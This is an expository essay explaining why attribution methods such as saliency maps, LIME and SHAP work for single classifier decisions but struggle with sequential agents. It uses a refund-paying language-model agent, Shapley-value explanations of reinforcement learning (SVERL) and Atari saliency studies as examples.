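# Why explaining a sequential agent differs from explaining a single classifier decision

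## What does it take to explain a classifier's decision, and what does an agent add?

Explainable artificial intelligence (explainable AI) is the study of methods that show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Its best-known methods explain one decision by a classifier, a system that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a form, to a category. A sequential agent takes a series of actions, each of which can change the situation it faces next. The result people judge it by may come long after the action that caused it. Examples include game-playing programs, robots, self-driving cars, and language models that search files, write to customers and make payments. Much of what researchers know about explanation comes from classifiers, and comparing agents with them makes the difficulties of explaining agents easier to see.

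### Explaining a single output

A classifier is a function $y = f(x)$, where $x$ is the input, made up of features, and $y$ is the output. For example, an online retailer might use a classifier to screen refund requests for fraud. The features of a request might include the sum claimed and the age of the customer's account. The output is a probability of fraud, and the retailer flags any request that scores above 0.5. A clerk handling a flagged request will want to know what raised its score. Feature attribution assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to this one output.

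For images the features are pixels, and one way to score them is to use gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear model, in which the score for a class $c$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$ and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but in the immediate neighbourhood of one image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with weights

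$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The absolute values of these weights, displayed as an image, form a saliency map. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, and its brightest pixels are the ones where a small change would affect the class score most.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no gradients and no access to the inside of the classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, break the input into components that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. They then make thousands of variations of the input by switching components off at random, and run the classifier on each. Finally they fit a simple linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

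$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where $z$ is a variation, $z'$ is the list of components still present in it, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger the closer $z$ lies to the original input. A cap on the number of components keeps the explanation short. For a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu, the result might be that "sneeze" and "headache" count for the diagnosis and "no fatigue" counts against it.

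Such a list can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model before seeing LIME's explanations and three did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This example favours attribution because the fault was visible in the input.

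Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. A player's Shapley value is the average of what the player adds on joining, taken over all the orders in which the players could join. For a set of players $F$ and a payoff $v(C)$ for each group $C$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr].$$

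The bracketed term is what player $i$ adds to the group $C$, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the players in $C$ come before $i$. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 each and a third holds 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so each party's value is one third despite the difference in seats.

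In attribution the players are features, and $v(C)$ is the classifier's output when only the features in $C$ are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their widely used method SHAP on this idea. Suppose the retailer's classifier gives an average request a fraud probability of 0.10. Knowing only the sum claimed raises it to 0.30, knowing only that the account is new raises it to 0.20, and knowing both raises it to 0.80. There are two orders in which the features can come in:

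| Order | Added by sum claimed | Added by account age |
|---|---|---|
| Sum claimed first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Account age first | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The two values add up to 0.70, the difference between the starting point of 0.10 and the output of 0.80. Neither feature alone would have triggered the flag, and averaging over the orders divides their joint effect between them.

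The method is appealing because Shapley values are provably the only scores that meet four conditions: the scores add up to the full change in output, features with identical effects get identical scores, a feature with no effect gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of the models' scores. Computing the values exactly requires evaluating $2^n$ groups for $n$ features, so for anything but small inputs analysts estimate them from a sample.

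### What the explanation takes for granted

The classifier can't simply be run "knowing only the sum claimed", because it needs a complete request and, like most models, has no way to leave a feature out. Someone has to choose what replaces the missing value. LIME greys out a patch of the image, while SHAP averages the output over values that the feature might have had. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, what model behaviour they analyse and how they summarise each feature's influence.

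Different ways of filling in the missing feature values give different explanations of the same decision. One method draws them from cases that resemble the present one in its known features. Another ignores the known features, which can produce impossible combinations, such as an account opened yesterday with ten years of purchases. Suppose a model returns its first feature, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and the two features are correlated. The first method gives the unused feature $x_2$ a non-zero Shapley value, because $x_2$ carries information about $x_1$, while the second gives it a value of zero.

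Beechey and colleagues make a similar point with a car that reads a direction and a distance off a road sign and turns right. If the car would pick a side at random whenever the direction was missing, the direction scores 0.5 and the distance 0. If the distance alone would also have sent it right, each scores 0.25. The car behaves the same way in both cases when it sees the complete sign.

Attribution also needs an input that exists before the classifier runs and doesn't depend on its earlier decisions. A refund request meets this condition, so an analyst can vary it one feature at a time. Attribution needs a single output as well, complete when the classifier returns it. The computation that produces this output can have any number of steps. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) counts even models with many rounds of internal computation as static, provided that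 people evaluate them on one prediction at a time.

Within these limits, attribution can be fairly stable. Chaduvula and colleagues trained two classifiers to pick out IT jobs from job advertisements, then checked whether the ranking of features stayed similar after small changes to the data. The rank correlation was 0.86 for a logistic regression on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. Stability does not guarantee faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the behaviour, because a method can give the same wrong answer every time.

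Many early advances in explainable AI centred on single-shot systems such as neural-network classifiers, according to *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026), which traces much of the field's identity to a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Five of the programme's 11 development teams worked only on classifying data, but three worked only on autonomous systems and three on both, according to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019).

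### The agent's loop

Now suppose the same retailer uses a language model agent to settle claims. The agent can search the company's policy documents, look up orders, write to customers and issue refunds. A customer's parcel has arrived late. At step 5 the agent opens an outdated late-delivery policy that sets the refund at 10 per cent of the price instead of the current 20 per cent. It then looks up the order, checks the courier's records and exchanges messages with the customer. At step 40 it refunds €10 on a €100 order, when it should have refunded €20.

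The case is invented, but existing benchmarks have the same features. In *$\tau$-Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark for customer-support agents, the rules are spread across 698 documents. A task requires an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, with a maximum of 33 calls. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), the builder of a support agent receives company records that contain different versions of some rules, and the builder cannot tell from the records which version is current.

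Researchers describe such a task with notation from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, which here covers the order database, the policy in force and what the customer wants. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as a search result or a customer's reply, and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment dynamics $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ then give the probability of each possible next state, and the agent may receive a reward $r_{t+1}$. The full sequence of observations and actions is called a run, or trajectory.

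The agent in the example never observes the whole state. It has the document it opened, and no sign that a newer one exists. The technical name for this is partial observability, and its consequence is that the latest observation is a poor basis for acting. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, therefore let the agent's choice depend on the history $h_t$, everything from earlier steps that it can draw on. The rule that turns a history into a probability for each action is the policy, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$. (The retailer's policy documents are unrelated to this use of the word.)

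Rewards add up to the return,

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1},$$

in which the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is a 1 for paying the right refund at step 40, then at step 5 a successful run has a return of $\gamma^{35}$. That is about 0.70 for $\gamma = 0.99$, and about 0.025 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

The value function $v^\pi$ gives the agent's expected return from a given situation if it follows its policy. The function $q^\pi$ gives the expected return after a particular action in that situation, and the difference $q^\pi - v^\pi$ is the action's advantage. Suppose that at step 5 the agent opens the current document in three runs out of four and the old one in the fourth. It then pays the right sum 90 per cent of the time after opening the current document and 10 per cent of the time after opening the old one.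 Without discounting, the value of the situation is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Opening the old document has an advantage of 0.10 − 0.70 = −0.60, even though nothing has visibly gone wrong at step 5.

### What changes when the agent is a language model

A language model fits this scheme easily. The history is its input text, which contains its instructions, its own earlier messages and tool calls, and the tools' outputs. The action is the text it writes next. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with earlier reinforcement learning for language models, where each task ended after one prompt and one response. A model used that way is close to a classifier with a very large set of possible outputs.

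Zhang and colleagues also separate text, which they treat as leaving the environment unchanged, from actions that gather information or change the environment. Opening the policy at step 5 gathers information, and paying at step 40 changes the retailer's accounts. The scheme is less convincing for customer service, where a message to the customer can draw out a new fact or an angry reply. The benchmark τ-bench treats such messages as actions. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) explains that the benchmark's database tools respond predictably, while a simulated customer's replies vary from run to run.

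Each step on its own still has the form $y = f(x)$, where $x$ is the history and $y$ is the next action. An analyst could attribute the €10 payment to parts of the history, and a good method would presumably pick out the 10 per cent clause in the old document. That answer would be true but would not help the retailer much, because the payment follows correctly from the clause. The retailer needs to know why that document was in the agent's history and why none of the next 34 steps corrected the mistake. Baier and colleagues make the general point that attribution on a policy network may show which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the agent's longer-term objective.

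The fraud classifier had no part in writing the request it judged, but by step 40 the agent has shaped most of its own input. For example, the old policy is in the history only because the agent opened the document at step 5. This also makes removing a feature ambiguous. Deleting the old document from the history at step 40 would leave any earlier message in which the agent promised the customer €10, but if the agent had never opened the document, it might not have made that promise.

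A clerk can check a fraud flag against the request that triggered it, but agent benchmarks such as τ-bench and *CXBench* (2026) score the whole run. When the conversation ends, τ-bench sets the reward by comparing the final database and the agent's required statements with a reference. *CXBench*, which tests customer-service work under company rules, gives one mark for the business result and another for following the required process. Two marks are more informative, since an agent can reach the right sum by an improper route, but both still apply to the run as a whole. A zero for the refund covers all 40 actions and doesn't single out step 5.

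## What is there to explain about an agent?

People who ask why the refund agent "did that" can mean different things. A clerk may want to know why it paid €10 and not some other sum, and the answer is the 10 per cent clause in the document it had opened. The retailer's manager may want to know what made the refund wrong, that is, how the agent's information affected the result. A supervisor may want to know what would have shown, halfway through, that the run was likely to fail. An out-of-date document is an excellent warning sign to anyone who knows about it, although that knowledge plays no part in what the agent does.

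*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) began to separate these questions for agents trained by reinforcement learning. A 2025 extension by Beechey and colleagues divides what there is to explain into behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Behaviour is the choice of an action in a given situation. An outcome is a measurable consequence of the agent's actions, for which they use the expected return. A prediction is an estimate of an outcome, made by the agent or by an observer with different information. Their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), has a separate calculation for each.

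### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

All three calculations use the Shapley formula, with the features of the agent's current state $s$ as the players. They differ in the payoff $v(C)$ for a group of known features $C$, which game theorists call the characteristic function. For behaviour, the payoff is the probability that the agent would choose action $a$ if it knew only the features in $C$:

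$$v_{\text{beh}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s').$$

$s_C$ stands for the values of the known features. The weight $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the share of time that an agent following the policy $\pi$ spends in state $s'$, out of all its time in states with those values. An agent that knows only these features therefore acts as the original policy does on average across the states it can't tell apart. Of all the policies that use only the features in $C$, this averaged policy is closest to the original in mean squared error.

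For predictions, the same average applies to an estimate of the return, $\hat v^\pi$:

$$v_{\text{pred}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat v^\pi(s').$$

Hiding a feature here changes what the observer knows, and the agent carries on as before. Outcomes need a payoff in which the agent itself has less to go on:

$$v_{\text{out}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_C}\bigl[G_t \mid s_t = s\bigr].$$

The policy $\mu_C$ chooses actions with the probabilities $v_{\text{beh}}(C)$ whenever the agent is in state $s$, and follows the original policy, with full information, everywhere else. Hiding a feature therefore changes how the agent acts in $s$, which can lead it to different states. The payoff is the return the agent collects from there. Attribution for a classifier considers only the effect on the classifier's output, so it has no equivalent of these later effects.

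The road-sign example from the previous section shows how far the three can diverge. The car passes two junctions. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. At the first junction both turns lead to the destination by equally short routes. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the run. Every action costs 1 and arriving earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Either feature is enough to tell the junctions apart, so direction and distance get equal scores throughout:

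| What the scores explain | First junction: no features known → both known | Score of each feature | Second junction: no features known → both known | Score of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.5 → 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.25 |
| Outcome (return) | 8 → 8 | 0 | 4 → 9 | 2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | 8.5 → 8 | −0.25 | 8.5 → 9 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign explains why the car turned right but doesn't affect how far the car travels. At the second, a car that couldn't read the sign would turn the wrong way half the time, for an average return of (9 − 1)/2 = 4, so the sign also affects the outcome. The prediction scores have a third meaning. The first sign lowers the estimate because it shows that the car has further to go than average.

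The same can happen with refunds. If the old and current policies had set the same refund for this order, the clause would still explain the payment, but opening the wrong version would not have changed the result.

### What a value function can't explain

Before SVERL, several research groups had applied SHAP to an agent's policy or to its value function. A value function estimates how well the agent will do, but Beechey and colleagues show with two small examples that its SHAP scores don't identify which features the agent needs to do well.

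The first is a grid of four squares, Gridworld-A, in which the best move is always north. Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds 10, so the return is 8 from the two squares in the bottom row and 9 from the two above. The features are the coordinates $x$ and $y$. An observer who knows neither estimates the return at 8.5, since the agent is equally likely to be in any of the squares. Suppose the agent is in the bottom row. Learning $y$ lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8, whether or not the observer already knows $x$, and learning $x$ never changes it. The Shapley value for this estimate is therefore −0.5 for $y$ and 0 for $x$. But the agent would go north and collect 8 even if it knew neither coordinate, so $y$ contributes nothing to its behaviour or the outcome.

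The second example is a game of tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, where the agent can at best draw. The opponent has two squares in a line, and the agent must block the third or lose. Under optimal play every position leads to a draw, so the value function is zero everywhere and all nine squares get a score of zero. SVERL's outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two squares, because an agent that couldn't see them might play elsewhere and lose.

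Both examples are extreme, because the policy is constant in one and the value function is constant in the other. Beechey and colleagues therefore also compared the two kinds of score in every state of a randomly built 80-state grid world, and found a persistent difference.

Scores on a value function still correctly describe what an observer can learn about the agent's prospects. For example, in a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the secret code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct and in the right place, which leaves two possible codes. According to Beechey and colleagues, this clue scores positively for behaviour and for the outcome, since it guides the next guess, but its prediction score is strongly negative. The agent's prospects are worse than after a clue of zero, which would have left only one code.

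A feature can also affect an agent's behaviour and its outcomes differently. In another small grid, knowing $x$ increases the agent's chance of choosing the best action more than knowing $y$ does. The two coordinates still contribute equally to the return, because knowing $x$ also makes the worst action more likely. Behaviour scores for the best action alone would make $x$ look more important.

Knowing a feature can even harm the agent. Beechey and colleagues describe a grid where the right move is east in square 1 and north in every other square. Square 2 is in the same row as square 1. An agent in square 2 that knows neither coordinate goes north with probability 6/7, because that is how often north is right, and its expected return is 6.83. If it knows only its row, it could be in square 1 or square 2, so it goes north with probability 2/3 and its expected return falls to 6.5. If it knows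 both coordinates, or $x$ alone, its expected return is 7. The row therefore contributes 6.5 − 6.83 = −0.33 if it is added first and 7 − 7 = 0 if it is added second, an average of about −0.17. Similarly, the outdated refund policy accurately records what the retailer once decided, but it makes the right refund less likely if the agent doesn't know that a newer version exists.

### How to hide a feature from an agent

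Like a classifier, a policy needs a complete input, so an outcome score depends on an assumption about what the agent would do with less information. One option is to train a new agent on each set of features, but training may fail to converge when important features are missing. Even if it succeeds, the new agent may have little in common with the original, particularly if the original was far from optimal. Another option is to replace each missing value with a special marker, but an agent trained without the marker won't necessarily treat it as "unknown". Beechey and colleagues instead average over the states the agent visits, which works for any existing policy without retraining.

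This choice affects the answer. In the previous section, one car ignores the distance and the other can also use it. Averaging over visited states gives both cars the same scores, because a distance of 10 miles occurs only at the first junction and so is enough to predict which way the car turns. An engineer might wrongly conclude that both cars use the distance.

Drawing the hidden values independently of the known ones would give the unused distance a score of zero, but it could also show the policy a sign that points left and gives 10 miles. No such sign exists on the car's route, so it's unclear what the policy's response to it would mean. For this reason, Beechey and colleagues prefer to average over visited states, though they accept that the choice may depend on the user. Because the two approaches can give different scores, readers need to know which one was used.

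The averaging is much harder for language-model agents. It requires many situations that share the known features and differ in the hidden ones. A grid world supplies such situations because the agent passes through the same few squares repeatedly. A language-model agent's history of 40 searches, messages and tool results will hardly ever occur twice, so an analyst would have to invent the other situations.

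A feature's score also depends on which states it is hidden in. SVERL's local outcome score hides the feature only in the state under study. For the refund agent, this would hide the old policy document at one step and let the agent read it again at the next, so the score could be small even if the document ruined the run. Beechey and colleagues also define a global version that hides the feature in every state, which is closer to asking what would have happened if the agent had never had the document. Averaging local scores doesn't always give a useful overview. For behaviour and predictions, the average over all the states an agent visits is exactly zero, because the scores measure departures from the average over those same states.

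### The cost of the scores, and how to read them

The largest worked example is a game of Minesweeper on a grid of 16 squares, which has about 175,000 states. Each square is a feature, so one explanation covers $2^{16}$ = 65,536 groups of known features. Explaining outcomes also requires an estimate of the return for each group, which Beechey and colleagues obtained by playing games to the end. They describe this example as close to the limit of exact computation.

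Beyond that limit, analysts have to sample. They pick a random order of the features and let the agent continue from state $s$ twice, once with the feature in question known and once with it hidden. The difference between the two returns is one sample, and the average of many samples approaches the Shapley value. Beechey and colleagues outline this procedure but don't test it. The procedure also needs a model of which states go with which known features, which is hard to learn in large environments.

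Suppose an analyst applies this to the refund agent, dividing its history into 40 pieces and taking 100 samples for each. Every sample needs two continuations, so explaining a single step takes 8,000 partial runs, each with its own tool calls and simulated customer. Scoring larger groups of features together would require fewer runs but give a coarser explanation.

Accurate scores can still mislead, since they measure how much a feature contributes, not why. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues reported that a simulated taxi's $y$ coordinate contributed more to its performance than its $x$ coordinate. They argued convincingly that knowing $x$ without $y$ made the taxi more likely to try to pick up a passenger in the wrong place, which carried a large penalty. Two years later they corrected the result because they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. Their argument had considered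 only some combinations of features. Other users will probably also find convincing explanations for wrong scores, since the people who designed the method did.

The Minesweeper example shows a better practice. Some unopened squares with mines under them had negative outcome scores, which suggested that seeing these squares made the agent more likely to open them. Beechey and colleagues treated this as a hypothesis and checked it by calculating separate behaviour scores, which supported it.

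### Training, the algorithm and the environment

SVERL takes the agent's policy as given and explains how that policy uses the features of a state. Suppose the refund agent always opens the first search result without checking for a newer version. It may do this because every policy document in its training tasks had only one version, and no feature of the present case would reveal that.

Some methods look for the cause in the training data. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes work by Gottesman and colleagues that searches for single recorded steps whose removal would greatly change the estimated return. However, according to *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, explanations in reinforcement learning tend to use whole trajectories because an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of past experiences.

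The best-known example is a method by Deshmukh and colleagues for agents that learn from a fixed collection of recorded runs. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), a reproducibility study of their work, describes the steps. A neural network turns each run into a list of numbers, so that similar runs have similar lists, and a clustering algorithm sorts the runs into groups. The researchers then train new policies, leaving out one group each time, and compare their decisions with those of a policy trained on all the runs. The explanation for a decision is the group whose absence changes it most. The study used data from a grid world, three Atari games and a simulated running robot.

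This answers a question that feature scores can't, and it does so by actually changing the training data. But two neural networks trained on the same data can differ by chance, so a changed decision isn't necessarily due to the missing runs. The method also requires retraining once per group, which is practical for a small game but hardly for a large language model, although an analyst could apply it to a short final stage of training. Knowing which experience was influential also doesn't settle what to do about it. Milani and colleagues note that a related method leaves it unclear how to change the training to remove an unwanted behaviour.

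Baier and colleagues list influential training data, human inputs, goals and the agent's history as factors that lead to a sequence of decisions. They also include the algorithm and the environment as things to explain. An explanation of the algorithm might cover how a planner searches for a plan, or how a learning method explores and assigns credit. This mainly interests technical users. The environment includes the agent's picture of it and any mismatch between that picture and reality.

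For the refund agent, the environment may well be the most useful thing to explain. If the retailer's search tool lists the old policy above the current one, every agent that relies on the ranking will make the same mistake. The retailer could fix this by removing the old file, without changing the agent. An explanation limited to the agent's decision policy would accurately describe its choice of the first result, but would direct attention to the agent rather than its environment.

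### How surveys divide the field

Reviewers differ on which of these distinctions they use to organise the research. Milani and colleagues sort 49 representative papers into three categories. "Feature importance" covers the immediate context of an action, "learning process and MDP" covers training experience and the components of the task, and "policy-level" covers long-term behaviour. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, formally describes a task by its states, actions, dynamics and rewards.) Milani and colleagues leave out papers that explain only the environment, because they are interested in the agent.

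Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) object in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that these categories overlap. A policy written as a readable program, for example, shows which features matter for an action and also describes the agent's long-term behaviour. They prefer to sort methods by the component that each makes understandable: the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. The most recent of the three surveys, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), reviews more than 250 papers. Saulières first asks whether a method explains a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action, and then how it does so.

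The same method can land in quite different places:

| Method | Milani and colleagues | Qing and colleagues | Saulières |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision tree trained to imitate the agent | Feature importance | Agent model | Policy |
| A slightly altered state in which the agent would act differently | Feature importance | Agent model | Action |
| A causal model of what actions lead to | Learning process and MDP | Agent model | Action |

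Each scheme obscures something. The first puts a decision tree for the whole policy in the same category as a heat map for a single action, and it groups training experience with rewards and models of the environment. The second puts all three of the table's methods under the agent's model, although they answer different questions, and it has no main branch for training experience. The third makes it easy to find methods for a given target but also lacks a heading for training experience.

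Saulières's scheme also groups together explanations of behaviour, predictions and outcomes. The survey lists 13 works that use SHAP or other Shapley values to explain an action. One of them scores features by their effect on the probabilities of actions, another by their effect on the value function, and the 2023 version of SVERL by their effect on the return. A reader who picked a method from this list could easily get a correct explanation of something other than what they wanted to explain.

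The third scheme shows how unevenly researchers have spread their efforts. Saulières counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain actions and only 13 that explain sequences. The first number needs some care because it includes 49 works that make the environment easier to understand, at least 18 of which did not have explanation as their main aim. The gap is still large, and the retailer's complaint about the refund concerns a sequence. Saulières suspects that the gap reflects the influence of classifiers, because most methods for classifiers explain either one decision or the whole model. The research on single actions fits this view, since 32 of the 90 works produce saliency maps and 15 others apply SHAP or LIME.

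## What do feature attributions show when they are applied one step at a time?

There is a good case for treating an agent as a classifier that runs many times. At each step, a language-model agent turns its history into an action, much as a classifier turns an input into a label. The model's weights don't change during the run, and everything the agent remembers is in the history. Anything that influenced an action must therefore have acted through a single call to the model, which is what attribution explains. By this reasoning, explaining all 40 of the refund agent's calls would explain everything it did.

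The mathematics seems to support this. Once the customer has made a request, the log-probability of the rest of the run is

$$\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t) + \sum_t \log P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The left sum covers the agent's choices and the right sum the environment's responses. At each step, Shapley values add up to the difference between $\log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ and a baseline. An analyst can therefore add up the scores from every step to account for all of the agent's choices. If that is enough to explain an agent, the task takes more computing than explaining a classifier but needs no new ideas.

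### Testing the argument

One difficulty is that the agent produced part of its own input. Suppose that at step 20 the refund agent writes itself a note that the refund is 10 per cent, based on the outdated document it opened at step 5. At step 40 both the document and the note are in its history. An analyst deletes them in turn and measures how likely the agent is to pay €10:

| Left in the history at step 40 | Probability of paying €10 |
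|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Document only | 0.93 |
| Note only | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.95 |

Leave-one-out attribution scores each piece of the history by the effect of deleting it alone. The document and the note score 0.02 each, because either is enough to produce the payment. Their Shapley values are 0.45 each. But the agent wrote the note only because it had read the document. If it had never opened the document, the history would have contained neither, and the probability of the payment would have been 0.05. Opening the document therefore raised the probability by 0.90, twice its Shapley value and 45 times its leave-one-out score.

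The analyst could recover the missing half by also explaining step 20 and passing the note's score back to the document. That works in this example because the note depends entirely on the document. In a real run, the note would depend on other things too, and the analyst would need to know what the agent would have written without the document and how the later steps would have changed. Chaduvula and colleagues say that step-level SHAP or LIME needs, among other things, a way to combine local explanations before it can explain an agent's run.

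The input also doesn't include the consequences of an action. At step 5, attribution might show that the agent opened the old document because its title matched the search terms. The scores would be the same if the retailer had never changed its policy and the document were still correct, because the history at step 5 would be the same. Attribution at this step therefore can't show whether opening the document was a mistake.

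The outcome also depends on the environment, which the agent's policy doesn't describe. Sometimes the relevant fact never reaches the model. Sehgal (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, examined 720 runs of a tool-using agent and found that the surrounding software had cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before passing them on. The model had room for more, since the largest prompt filled under 6 per cent of what it could read. In one trace from a live system, the cut removed all 128 records with evidence of the fault under investigation. Attribution can only score text in the model's input, so an analyst who looked only there would have found no sign that these records were missing.

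Removing a whole tool to measure its contribution raises a related problem. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) points out that this method assumes the rest of the agent's environment stays the same. That assumption is doubtful when the agent also observes its environment through the tool. If the retailer disabled the order-lookup tool, for example, the agent would lose both an action and everything it could have learned from the order database.

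Finally, adding up the scores explains only how likely the agent's actions were, but the retailer wants to know why the refund was wrong. A run can fail even when every action in it was likely. The formula above contains no reward, so no way of dividing it among the steps can explain the outcome.

The argument does establish a narrower point, that attribution at step 40 can show whether the €10 came from the policy document or from a sum the customer asked for. If the harm and its cause are in the same call, that may be all an investigator needs. For example, a company whose agent has emailed private data to a stranger will want to know which text in the history prompted the email. But as the road-sign example showed, explaining a decision doesn't explain how well the agent performs.

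### Saliency maps for game-playing agents

Much of the experience with step-by-step attribution comes from agents that play Atari video games. The agent sees the screen as pixels, and its network gives each possible action a number, called a logit, that determines how likely the agent is to choose it. Greydanus and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small region of the screen and measured how much the logits changed. If $I$ is the original screen, $I'$ is the screen blurred around one point, and $\ell$ is the list of logits, the saliency of that point is

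$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \ell(I) - \ell(I') \rVert^2.$$

Repeating this across the screen produces a saliency map for the agent's choice of action. Applying the same procedure to the agent's estimate of its future reward produces a second map.

The formula adds up the changes in all the logits, so a region can score highly because it affects actions the agent didn't take. In chess, removing a queen from the board changes the merits of almost every move, so a high score for the queen does little to explain the move the agent chose. *Explain Your Move* (Puri et al., 2020) therefore makes the score specific to one action. A region scores highly only if removing it makes the chosen action less attractive compared with the others and leaves roughly unchanged how the other actions compare with each other. The score combines these two measurements with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is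 low.

Both methods score regions of the screen at one moment, but researchers have often used the maps to support claims about an agent's strategy. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods and found 46 such claims, in 11 papers. In all 46, researchers assumed the agent was focusing on the bright regions, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

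Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by changing the state of the game rather than blurring the screen. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters move an object or alter the score and then draws a valid screen. Blurring can produce a screen that the game would never display, and the network's response to such a screen may mean little.

The best-known of the three explanations concerns Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A good player opens a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can reach the bricks at the top. Saliency maps light up around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when the experimenters shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it became stronger when they moved the bricks right and weaker when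 they moved them left. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern.

The other tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, perhaps because the agent used it to track its route. Atrey and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers, reset it to zero every few moves, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's rewards by differing amounts, usually because it died earlier, while the saliency of the score hardly changed. The saliency map correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but it showed almost nothing about how the agent used the score or how much a particular change would affect its rewards.

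The third explanation was that the agent attends to nearby enemies, since enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached. In 1,000 frames of play, two of the five enemies showed a statistically significant correlation between distance and saliency, but in opposite directions (0.12 and −0.28). When the experimenters moved the enemies themselves, those two correlations shrank to about −0.02 and −0.03, and none of the five was significant.

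The experiments didn't clearly support any of the three explanations. They covered only two games and one type of agent, so they don't show how often claims based on saliency are wrong. They also tested whether saliency follows a concept, not whether the agent does. For example, the Breakout experiment didn't measure where the agent sent the ball, and an agent might aim at tunnels on only one side of the screen. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with experiments, and the evidence supports at least that much caution.

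### A comparison with language-model agents

Chaduvula and colleagues compared attribution on classifiers with explanations of language-model agents and concluded that attribution methods "cannot be applied reliably" to diagnose failures in an agent's run. The classifier half of their study produced the stable feature rankings described earlier. For the agent half, they collected 50 runs on the airline tasks of τ-bench and 33 on AssistantBench, where agents research questions on the web.

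A language model, GPT-5, read the transcript of each run and marked whether the agent had violated any of six requirements. These included acting in line with the user's intent, using tools correctly and keeping consistent track of the state of the task. The judge didn't know whether the run had succeeded. (The reliability of such judges is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

On the airline tasks, the judge found inconsistent state tracking in 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones. The paper's headline result, that such errors are 2.7 times as common in failures, comes from these figures. Runs with the error succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time, 49 per cent less often than runs without it (73.5 per cent).

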